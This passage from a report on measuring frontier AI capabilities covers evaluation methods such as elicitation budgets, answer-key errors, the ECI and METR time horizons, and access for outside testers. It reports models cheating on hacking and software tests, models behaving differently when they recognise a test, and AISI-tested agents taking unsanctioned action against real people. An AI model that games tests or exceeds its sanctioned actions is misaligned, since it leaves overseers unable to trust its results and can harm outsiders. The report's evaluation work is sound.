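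Employees who report what they know can still risk losing their careers. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company, with monthly updates on the investigation. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who runs the company's servers might be the first to notice an unlisted model but might have no protection under SB 53 for reporting it. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act.

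Widening the law to cover all staff and contractors would be an easy improvement. The protection could apply only to reports made to a named government office, in case companies worry about employees leaking trade secrets.

Even well-protected whistleblowers can't supply regular measurements. They come forward unpredictably, often know only their own team's work, and are sometimes mistaken. A company may have no whistleblowers because it is honest or because it has frightened its staff. An overview's owner should therefore treat a whistleblower's report as a reason to investigate, and record it as unverified until someone has checked it. Checking may be hard because, as LaRoche points out, the state laws don't specify what evidence developers must keep after an incident, so the logs may be gone by the time an investigator arrives.

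### Studying foreign models

American and European regulators have little power over a developer abroad that sells nothing in their markets, but they can still test what it releases. If the weights are public, testers can examine the model more thoroughly than many domestic ones, because they can remove its refusals, train it further and run it for as long as they like without the developer's permission. AISI and its American counterpart used a public release in July 2026 to test the Chinese model Kimi K3. If the model is closed, testers may be able to buy an ordinary account, but the developer can then see what they ask and cut them off.

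Tests of a foreign developer's released models show the minimum it can do, but not how much stronger its internal models are. Officials could make a rough guess by assuming that it waits about as long as American developers do to release a model, but companies differ, and a government might ask a developer to hold back a model with military uses. Published research, job advertisements and chip imports can suggest that a developer is working on something new, but they can't replace testing the model.

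Anthropic and OpenAI noted in their joint statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. A foreign developer might have found the same weaknesses in cryptography and told only its own government, or nobody. Testers could at least test its released models on similar mathematical problems. If those models came close to solving them, it would be sensible to assume that its unreleased models already could solve them.

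## Testing each system, and testing it again

A system whose registry entry reads "solved 31 of 100 hacking tasks" might have solved some of the other 69 with a larger budget or a better harness. Chance alone can also hide an ability. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Other failures have little to do with how hard the task is. AISI reviewed 6,390 records of its own agent tests and found problems that included refusals and faulty use of tools. Some models also behave differently when they recognize a test.

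A pass is stronger evidence, but the tester still has to check that it is genuine, because the model may have seen the answer in training or found a way to cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, and CAISI has built a tool to search its old test records for cheating. Even a genuine pass doesn't show that the system is reliable. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites an agent test on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times.

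### Building a test around a decision

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers start by writing down why they are testing. The network is a group of nine countries and the European Union. The guide mainly covers tests that software can score and leaves most of the problems specific to agents to other guides, but the steps for testing agents are much the same.

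Suppose a health agency has to decide whether to warn hospitals about Ostrel 2, the invented open-weight model from the sample registry entry. The figures in this example are also invented.

The agency wants to know whether an attacker could use Ostrel 2 to break into a hospital that is a month behind on its software updates. The testers build a copy of such a network, because a general hacking score wouldn't show this, and count an attempt as a success if the model reads a fake patient record. A public test would be quicker, but the model may have trained on its answers, and the best models may already score close to the maximum. New tests can be expensive. The head of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder version of one popular hacking test would need unpublished software flaws. These can cost $50,000 to $100,000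 each, and hostile governments bid for them too.

Next, the testers need a human baseline, because a success rate of 15% means little unless they know how hard the task is for people. Five security professionals try the break-in and take nine hours on average. Many real tests have weaker baselines. AISI has timed people on just over a third of its narrow hacking tasks and relies on experts' guesses for the rest.

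The testers then set the elicitation effort: two weeks of work on the harness, a copy of the model with its refusals removed, and 20 attempts of ten million tokens each. If they were comparing several models, they would have to grade every model's answers the same way. But the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts that prompts and settings may differ between models when the aim is to find each model's best performance, since a prompt that suits one model can hold another back. It asks testers to record every change and its effect on the score.

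They also need to know whether the budget is large enough. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends plotting the score against the number of tokens spent. If the line is still rising when the test ends, the score is only a lower bound. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a test of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Similarly, a METR note on metrics (2026) says that a plain score is enough when extra spending barely changes it, but that the metric has to account for spending when it matters a lot.

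Ostrel 2 succeeds in four of its 20 attempts. When the testers read the records, they find that one success used a password they had left in a file by mistake, so they reduce the score to three.

Such corrections can change a result greatly. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. R&D World lists three estimates of the length of software task the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

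Finally, the testers state the uncertainty. Three successes in 20 attempts is 15%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 36%. At $0.60 per million tokens, an attempt costs $6, so a successful break-in costs about $40 on average (6 / 0.15), and between $17 and $115 across the plausible range. Any of these prices is low enough to justify a warning, so the agency doesn't need to pay for more attempts. Twenty attempts would have been far too few if the agency had wanted to know whether the model passed a legal threshold of 20%.

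The agency should also tell hospitals that nobody was defending the test network. A real hospital might notice and stop the attack, or might have weaknesses that the copy lacked.

### AISI's estimate of the pace of hacking progress

AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, where length is the time a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Tasks get 2.8 times as long in a year at the first rate (2^(12/8)) and 5.9 times at the second. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

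The February estimate did not depend on any single model, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests on software tasks. The measurements of the newest models are much less reliable. AISI's tests included only six tasks of eight hours or more and had few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can't show the upper limit of its ability.

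AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, which it knew was too few to show the models' full ability. It kept the cap so that it could compare results over time, and because without it the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a task length. AISI later estimated that raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased the task length for the leading models from about two hours to 14. The larger budget also made the trend across the past year's models about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of four months, for example, to two and a half.

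An overview should therefore never give a doubling time without also giving the token budget. AISI's figures are good evidence that this ability doubles in months rather than years, and that a test from six months ago is badly out of date. They are much less useful for predicting when a model will reach a particular ability.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. An attacker has to do both, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the evidence for the two claims is very different.

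There is strong evidence of a jump in models' ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure this skill, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while others had used the stronger version that Anthropic gave its partners in April. Both models also scored near the maximum on several of the tests, which hid the difference between them.

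Epoch AI knew of no flaw-finding test on which the best models still had room to improve, so it looked at how many flaws people had found. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 organizations in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to this work, so people were also searching much harder. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

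The maintainers of curl, widely used software that other AI tools had already checked, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The model may have been no better at searching than the earlier tools, or there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI concluded that any advantage probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious, which can still save people a lot of time.

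A fair test would give the old and new models the same budget and the same code, with flaws that only the testers know about. Until someone runs such a test, an overview should list finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities and mark the gain in finding them as unclear.

### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in the company's Codex software with web access, solved 49 of them for $116 in total. It seemed at first to have failed several more, but the physicists rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

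The answer key is therefore becoming one of the weakest parts of a hard test. If the researchers had trusted it, they would have published a lower score, and readers would have blamed the model for errors in the key. When a strong model's answer differs from the key, testers could ask another expert to solve the problem without seeing either answer. They should also recheck a few answers that match the key, because rechecking only the apparent failures can raise the score but never lower it. Some of the physicists had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so a model and the key could share an error, though this is probably rare.

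One failure in the same test is weak evidence about the model's ability. With web access, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never answered one of the problems because it kept reaching its output length limit, but it solved the same problem without web access. With web access, Opus solved 46 of the 50 problems and Astra solved 49, but Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once in each condition. The 95% intervals are roughly 81% to 97% for Opus and 90% to nearly 100% for Astra, so the difference of three problems could easily be luck.

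### 1,920 test sets a year

Suppose an overview covers 40 models in six domains, such as hacking and biology, with a low-effort and a high-effort set of tests in each. That makes 40 × 6 × 2 = 480 sets of tests. Repeating them every quarter makes 1,920 a year, or about 37 a week.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that compares agents, gives a rough idea of the cost. It spent about $40,000 running nine models on nine tests, or about $490 for each pairing of a model and a test. Hugging Face estimates that eight repeats, enough for a statistically credible result, would raise the total to about $320,000. At those rates, 1,920 sets would cost about $950,000 with single runs, or $7.6 million with repeats. The real cost would probably be higher, because half the sets are high-effort tests and the estimate leaves out paying the staff who build the tests and read the records.

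Testers can avoid many repeat runs by stopping early. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes free software that ends a series of runs once the estimate is precise enough or more runs have stopped changing it. In trials on public tests, such as mathematics problems and writing tasks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. A tester who had planned fewer repeats would save less. Stopping early is risky when successes are rare, since a single success may be what the tester is looking for, so the software requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

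Shortening tests saves less computing for agents than for ordinary question sets. Researchers have cut the computing needed for question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping models in nearly the same order, but the best reduction for agent tests is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Sharing results may save more. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay for almost the same runs, then publish a single number that others can't build on. If they published the full records, other testers could spend their money on new tests.

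The largest saving comes from skipping tests that are unlikely to change a decision. In an invented quarter, 12 of the 40 models are new or have changed:

| Tests in the quarter | Number |
|---|---|
| Low-effort tests of the 12 models in all six domains | 72 |
| High-effort tests where a score is near a threshold or was still rising when the tokens ran out | 15 |
| High-effort tests chosen at random from everything skipped | 10 |
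| Total | 97 |

That is 388 a year, about a fifth of the full load. The random tests check whether the rationing works. If they keep revealing abilities that the low-effort tests missed, the low-effort tests are too weak. Such misses are most likely with the newest models, which AISI found gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

### When to test again

Retests, like updates to registry entries, should happen after events such as the release of a new version, as well as on a regular schedule. AISI published its first results for Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and then received a newer version under the same name. The newer version completed one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had managed before. Anyone who retested only when a product's name changed would have missed this.

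Different events call for different tests, and some require no new runs at all:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The weights change | Low-effort tests in every domain, then high-effort tests where scores have moved |
| Someone builds a better harness, or tokens get much cheaper | High-effort tests only |
| The best models score near the maximum | Switch to a harder test, and run it on a few older models so that the results connect |
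| Someone finds a mistake in the answer key or scoring rule | Mark the stored answers again |
| The developer weakens or removes a safeguard | Test the safeguards again; the underlying ability is the same |
| An incident, or a related model, reveals an unexpected ability | Test that ability in the model and its close relatives |

A tester can't assume that a new version kept all the abilities of the old one. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, even as their average scores rose. If none of these events affects a widely used model, a small retest every six months is probably enough to catch improvements in elicitation.

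The owner of the overview can check whether retesting keeps up by recording how many days pass between each event and the new result. If that number grows for several months, readers are relying on increasingly outdated scores.

### What outside testers need

Outside testers of a closed model depend on its developer for access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access and matches them to how much a model has changed.

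| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read the answers | A minimum, such as the standing instructions the model runs under | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| 2 | Also see some internal signals and train the model further | Also how the developer ran its own tests | A significant jump in ability |
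| 3 | Examine and change the model's internal workings | Also its full test reports | A step change, or a release decision that depends on the tests |

Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also exposes more of the developer's secrets. For example, someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each word can work out parts of its design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving testers temporary accounts.

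Testers could do much of the work for an overview without the deepest access to a model. Most importantly, they need a version that doesn't refuse requests, a way to switch off the classifiers, and enough tokens. Charnock and colleagues class the first two as forms of the shallowest access, because testers still see only the model's answers.

Giving testers access to unrestricted models can itself be dangerous. AISI tested seven models in simulated attacks, with the developers' classifiers turned off and internet access enabled, to see what the models could do under realistic conditions. Some of the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, and AISI has since changed its security measures. Developers can reasonably ask for proof of secure containment before they give testers an unrestricted model.

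Time is often testers' scarcest resource. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they now got days instead of weeks, often through a connection shared with other testers that limited how much they could run. Suppose a tester wants to run 100 tasks ten times each, using ten million tokens per attempt, or ten billion in total. At a hypothetical limit of one million tokens a minute, the runs would take almost seven days without a break, so a tester with a week of access would have no time to fix a mistake.

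Developers reasonably object that longer tests delay releases and that the model may change before the 20 days are over. One answer is to give testers an earlier version for the long tests and the final version for a quick repeat. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, would start testing even earlier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing.

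Developers grant most of this access voluntarily. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, says outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims and add independence and expertise, but recommends them only "where appropriate". Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies, and he attributed the short deadlines and limited access to this dependence.

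When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let it read the model's unedited reasoning and use a version described as "railfree", but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR still reported the record rate of cheating, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI blocked other findings. A better agreement would let the developer remove details that could help an attacker but give it no say over the scores or the tester's conclusions. An overview should also record next to each result who had the right to approve it.

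## Combining test results into a picture of the whole

Testing 40 models in six domains produces hundreds of scores, and few officials will read them all. Epoch AI, METR and the OECD each publish a summary of what AI can do. Epoch AI puts models on a single scale, METR converts models' results into hours of human work, and the OECD asks experts to compare AI with human abilities. These summaries are useful, but they describe individual models or the best available systems, so none measures aggregate capability.

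### One scale from 41 benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A simple average wouldn't work because different models are given different tests, and a model given only easy ones would have a misleadingly high average. When Ho and colleagues introduced the method, they had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

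Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model to a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

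| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

For a model with an ECI of 150 taking ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.966, which gives an expected score of about 72%. In practice Epoch AI knows the scores but not the capabilities, so it looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. A score of 72% on ARC-AGI alone would suggest an ECI of about 150. If the same model scored 50% on WeirdML, that would suggest 145.4, and its final ECI would be a compromise between these and its other results. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

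Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully capture a model's abilities. They found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. That is a serious problem for an overview, because a model built only for hacking could look unimpressive.

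Even for a general model, the average can hide a jump in one field, such as Claude Opus 4.8's rise from 32% to 56% on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The model gained three ECI points, which would explain that rise only if the test had a slope of about 0.33, much steeper than ARC-AGI's. It had therefore probably improved more at mathematics than in general. Epoch AI also calculates indices for particular fields, including hacking, and describes them in *Domain-specific ECI*. These would usually be more useful for an overview than the general index.

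A high ECI also doesn't mean a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon is easier to understand. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will have a 50% chance of success. METR times paid professionals on most of the tasks, then runs each model six times on each task. It fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

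GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon measures how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The professionals METR timed started with little background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the project.

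Whether 50% is a suitable level depends on the use. A hospital wouldn't accept software that fails half the time, but an attacker who can try again might accept a much lower success rate. METR also reports an 80% horizon. In January, METR (2026) explained that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no mistakes in any of them.

The task set has been METR's main difficulty. It mostly covers software engineering, machine learning and hacking. In March, METR (2026) said it had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. It had measured human times for just five of its 31 longest tasks and had estimates for the rest (METR, 2026). To measure a model, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Understanding AI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it hard to put an upper limit on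 the model's ability. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving quickly on tasks that software can mark, but did worse on those that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

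Outside checks suggest the trend is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that remains untested.

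### Ratings by experts

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators cover abilities that Epoch AI and METR mostly leave out, such as social skills and handling objects. The indicators consist of nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a system at level 5 can do everything a person can in that field. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, about 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing specialists developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them. The developers used test results and competitions where they could and their own judgement elsewhere.

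OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts AI at level 3 in four fields: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It puts AI at level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, critical thinking, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. A minister can understand these ratings without knowing about benchmarks.

However, the ratings date from November 2024, when GPT-4o was one of the most advanced language models. The experts rated problem solving at level 2, partly because language models were too unreliable. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra solved almost all the physics problems in TheoPhysEval. The OECD planned a first update for early 2026 and monthly expert surveys after that. But even a current edition would have only five levels, so AI could improve a lot without reaching the next one.

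Each of the nine ratings is for the best AI in its field, whatever kind it is, but readers could also mistake the ratings for a description of one system. Creativity gets a 3 partly because of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while the OECD considers language models typical of level 2.

### Whether the steps on a scale are equal

Epoch AI describes its index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like this. The Celsius scale does, because going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. Claiming that AI progress is speeding up, slowing down or exponential requires a scale with equal steps, but ranking one model above another doesn't.

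Lewis points out that a test score is two steps away from what people care about. The score has to reflect the skill the test measures, and that skill has to reflect real ability. If these links are loose, scores can still be good enough for ranking, but not for measuring how much better one system is than another. Fast footballers tend to be better than slow ones, but running twice as fast doesn't make someone twice as good at football.

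The ECI's formula determines the size of each step. With a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Nothing in the scores shows that the second improvement is really twice as big. Ho and colleagues tried a different curve, which fitted the data about equally well. Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters less than the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, whether it tests chess puzzles or coding.

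The benchmarks also change, because researchers write new ones to challenge the latest models. Progress on both the ECI and METR's scale seems to have sped up in 2024. That year, developers began to release models trained to reason at length, and researchers published many new reasoning tests. Lewis found that the newer benchmarks had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. Part of the acceleration could therefore come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models, though Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive.

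METR's scale has a true zero and real units, but equal numbers of hours may not represent equal amounts of ability. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. If ability rose in proportion to the horizon, that 426-minute increase would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Using multiples instead of minutes doesn't fully solve the problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

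The two scales can therefore give different impressions of the same progress. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Suppose a model scores 150 on the ECI and has a horizon of 1 hour, and its successors score 160 and 170. Progress on the ECI looks steady, at ten points each time. At that rate, the successors' horizons are 4 hours and 16 hours, so on METR's scale the first gain is 3 hours and the second is 12.

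A scale can still be useful without equal steps if it predicts something people care about. A commenter on Lewis's post noted that engineers build models to predict the results they need from what they can measure, and check those models continually. Even temperature is partly a convention, since cooling something by one degree is far harder near absolute zero than at room temperature. The ECI has passed one such check. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the AI models METR had measured to work out how the index relates to time horizons, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation (in the logarithm of the horizon), compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark.

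This is a good defence of the ECI for predictions that somebody has checked, but not for new ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from the ECI with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' tasks were different and much messier, which probably explains a lot of the gap, but anyone who used the ECI to predict how AI would perform on that work would have greatly overestimated it.

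Lewis's objection matters most for claims about speed. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy depends on AI progress going twice as fast as it did before AI contributed much to the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR used the ECI and found that the speed of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Another scale could rank every model in the same order and still give an answer outside that range. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate by other means, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A threshold based on how long comparable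 research projects take would be better, because a month is the same length whichever models are involved.

### Five systems and three summaries

Even a perfect scale of ability would describe only one model at a time. The five systems here are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that nobody uses more than one of them.

| System | Hacking tasks solved, out of 100 | Price per attempt | Who can use it | Users |
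|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 82 | $400 | Vetted organizations | 10,000 |
| Birch | 64 | $60 | The developer's staff and partners | 90,000 |
| Cedar | 55 | $20 | Anyone who pays | 9.9 million |
| Dogwood | 38 | $2 | Anyone can download it | 40 million |
| Elm | 21 | Free | Anyone with an account | 150 million |

Suppose that a system becomes dangerous when it solves more than 50 tasks. The best score is 82, three systems are above the threshold, and 10 million of the 200 million users, or 5%, have one of those three. Different events change different figures:

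| Event | Best score | Systems above 50 | Users with a system above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 3 | 5% |
| Alder improves to 90 | 90 | 3 | 5% |
| Dogwood improves to 52 | 82 | 4 | 25% |
| The developers withdraw Alder and Birch | 55 | 1 | About 5% |

Someone who followed only the best score would notice Alder's improvement but miss Dogwood's, which gives 40 million more people a dangerous ability that nobody can withdraw. Withdrawing Alder and Birch cuts the best score by a third but barely affects the share of users.

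The share also has a weakness, because it counts only people who already use each system. Anyone could pay for Cedar, so if "access" meant being able to get a system, the share would be close to 100% from the start. Dogwood's improvement would then show up in other ways: the lowest price for the ability would fall from $20 to $2, and no company would be able to monitor its use. An overview should therefore publish the lowest price and the terms of access beside the number of users.

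### How quickly abilities spread

The best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used Artificial Analysis's scores, which cover many kinds of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer lag for hacking alone, so defenders who rely on the general figure could think they have less time than they do. Both figures leave out models that developers haven't released, and the lag behind those is longer.

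Prices fall even when a model's abilities stay the same. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task attempt that costs $500 today would cost about $38 in a year and $3 in two years. Some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. At 13-fold a year, the drop over 18 months would have been only about 47-fold. An overview should therefore check the price of each important ability separately instead of applying the average to all of them.

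It is harder to find out what people do with these systems. Developers have the best records and have published some studies of them. Anthropic's Economic Index matched millions of conversations with Claude to a US government list of work tasks. In the first edition, from February 2025, about 37% of conversations involved software and mathematical work. OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) put computer programming at only about 4% of messages. The studies use different categories, but the companies also have different customers, so neither company's figures can stand for AI use in general. Both studies looked at chat, so they would have missed most of what agents do.

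Outsiders can sometimes detect AI use without the developer's help. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* ran 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government sources through software that detects AI-written text. In 2021 the software flagged almost nothing. By early 2026 it flagged an average of 7% of the text in the Chinese documents and 5% in the American ones. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The highest average, 13%, came from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes many of the country's AI rules. The uncertainty is too large to say which country's officials use AI more.

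This method is cheap, and anyone can repeat it every month. It can also reveal AI use that an official inventory omits. But detectors make mistakes, officials can edit their text to avoid detection, and a press release written with AI is not evidence of whether the same office uses AI for military planning.

One way to combine evidence about ability and spread is to record dates. For each important ability, an overview could list when the first system had it and when it became easier to get. The dates in this table are invented:

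| Milestone for one simulated attack | Date |
|---|---|
| First system to succeed in half its attempts | September 2025 |
| First such system on general sale | January 2026 |
| First such system anyone can download | July 2026 |
| One success costs less than $10 | October 2026 |

Defenders had ten months between the first success and the first download. If a system completes a harder attack in November 2026, they could plan for a similar period, though one past case is a weak basis for a forecast. Most of Lewis's objection also doesn't apply to these dates, because testers need to know only whether a system passed. The dates will be too late if testers use too few tokens or a poor harness. Testers can detect this error if they retest old models and find that they had the ability months earlier.

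### What many agents can do together

Tests of single models miss some of what happens when people run many agents at once. The simplest effect is that many agents can get through more work. Suppose an agent finds a serious flaw in 2% of the programs it examines (an invented figure). A thousand copies, each examining a different program, would find about 20 flaws. METR deliberately excludes this kind of work from its long tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could easily divide them up. This is a sensible way to measure difficulty, but it doesn't show how much an attacker could do by dividing work among many agents.

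Agents can also make up for one another's weaknesses. In another invented example, system A finds a flaw in 60% of attempts and can exploit 10% of the flaws it finds. System B finds a flaw in 10% of attempts and can exploit 60% of them. Alone, each completes an attack 6% of the time (0.6 × 0.1). If A searches and B attacks, they succeed 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), provided B can exploit the flaws A finds as often as those it finds itself. Listing the two abilities separately would also let someone spot such a pair before an attacker did.

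Teams can also do worse than single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., November 2026) found that agents in teams checked for problems less often and ignored more of the ones they noticed, partly because responsibility was spread among them. Naming one agent as safety lead helped. *Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., November 2026) simulated groups that shared resources and found that they did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. The sum of individual agents' scores may therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a group will do.

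Testing every combination would be impractical, since 40 models make 780 pairs. But nearly all the prominent agents in the AI Agent Index depend on three families of models, so testers could cover a lot of real use by testing a few common combinations. That dependence also creates a risk that a thousand agents built on the same model will all make the same mistake at once, which would appear as a single failure in a test of one agent.

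### If adoption is slower than capability

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on what AI can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's November results support this, as does the failure of the highest-ranked models to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees.

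If they are right, a map of capabilities is a poor guide to what will happen to jobs or schools. An official who wants to know how many accountants will need retraining would learn more from surveys of accounting firms than from the ECI. An overview would need to spend more on measuring how AI is used, currently one of its weakest parts, and could test less often in fields where adoption takes years.

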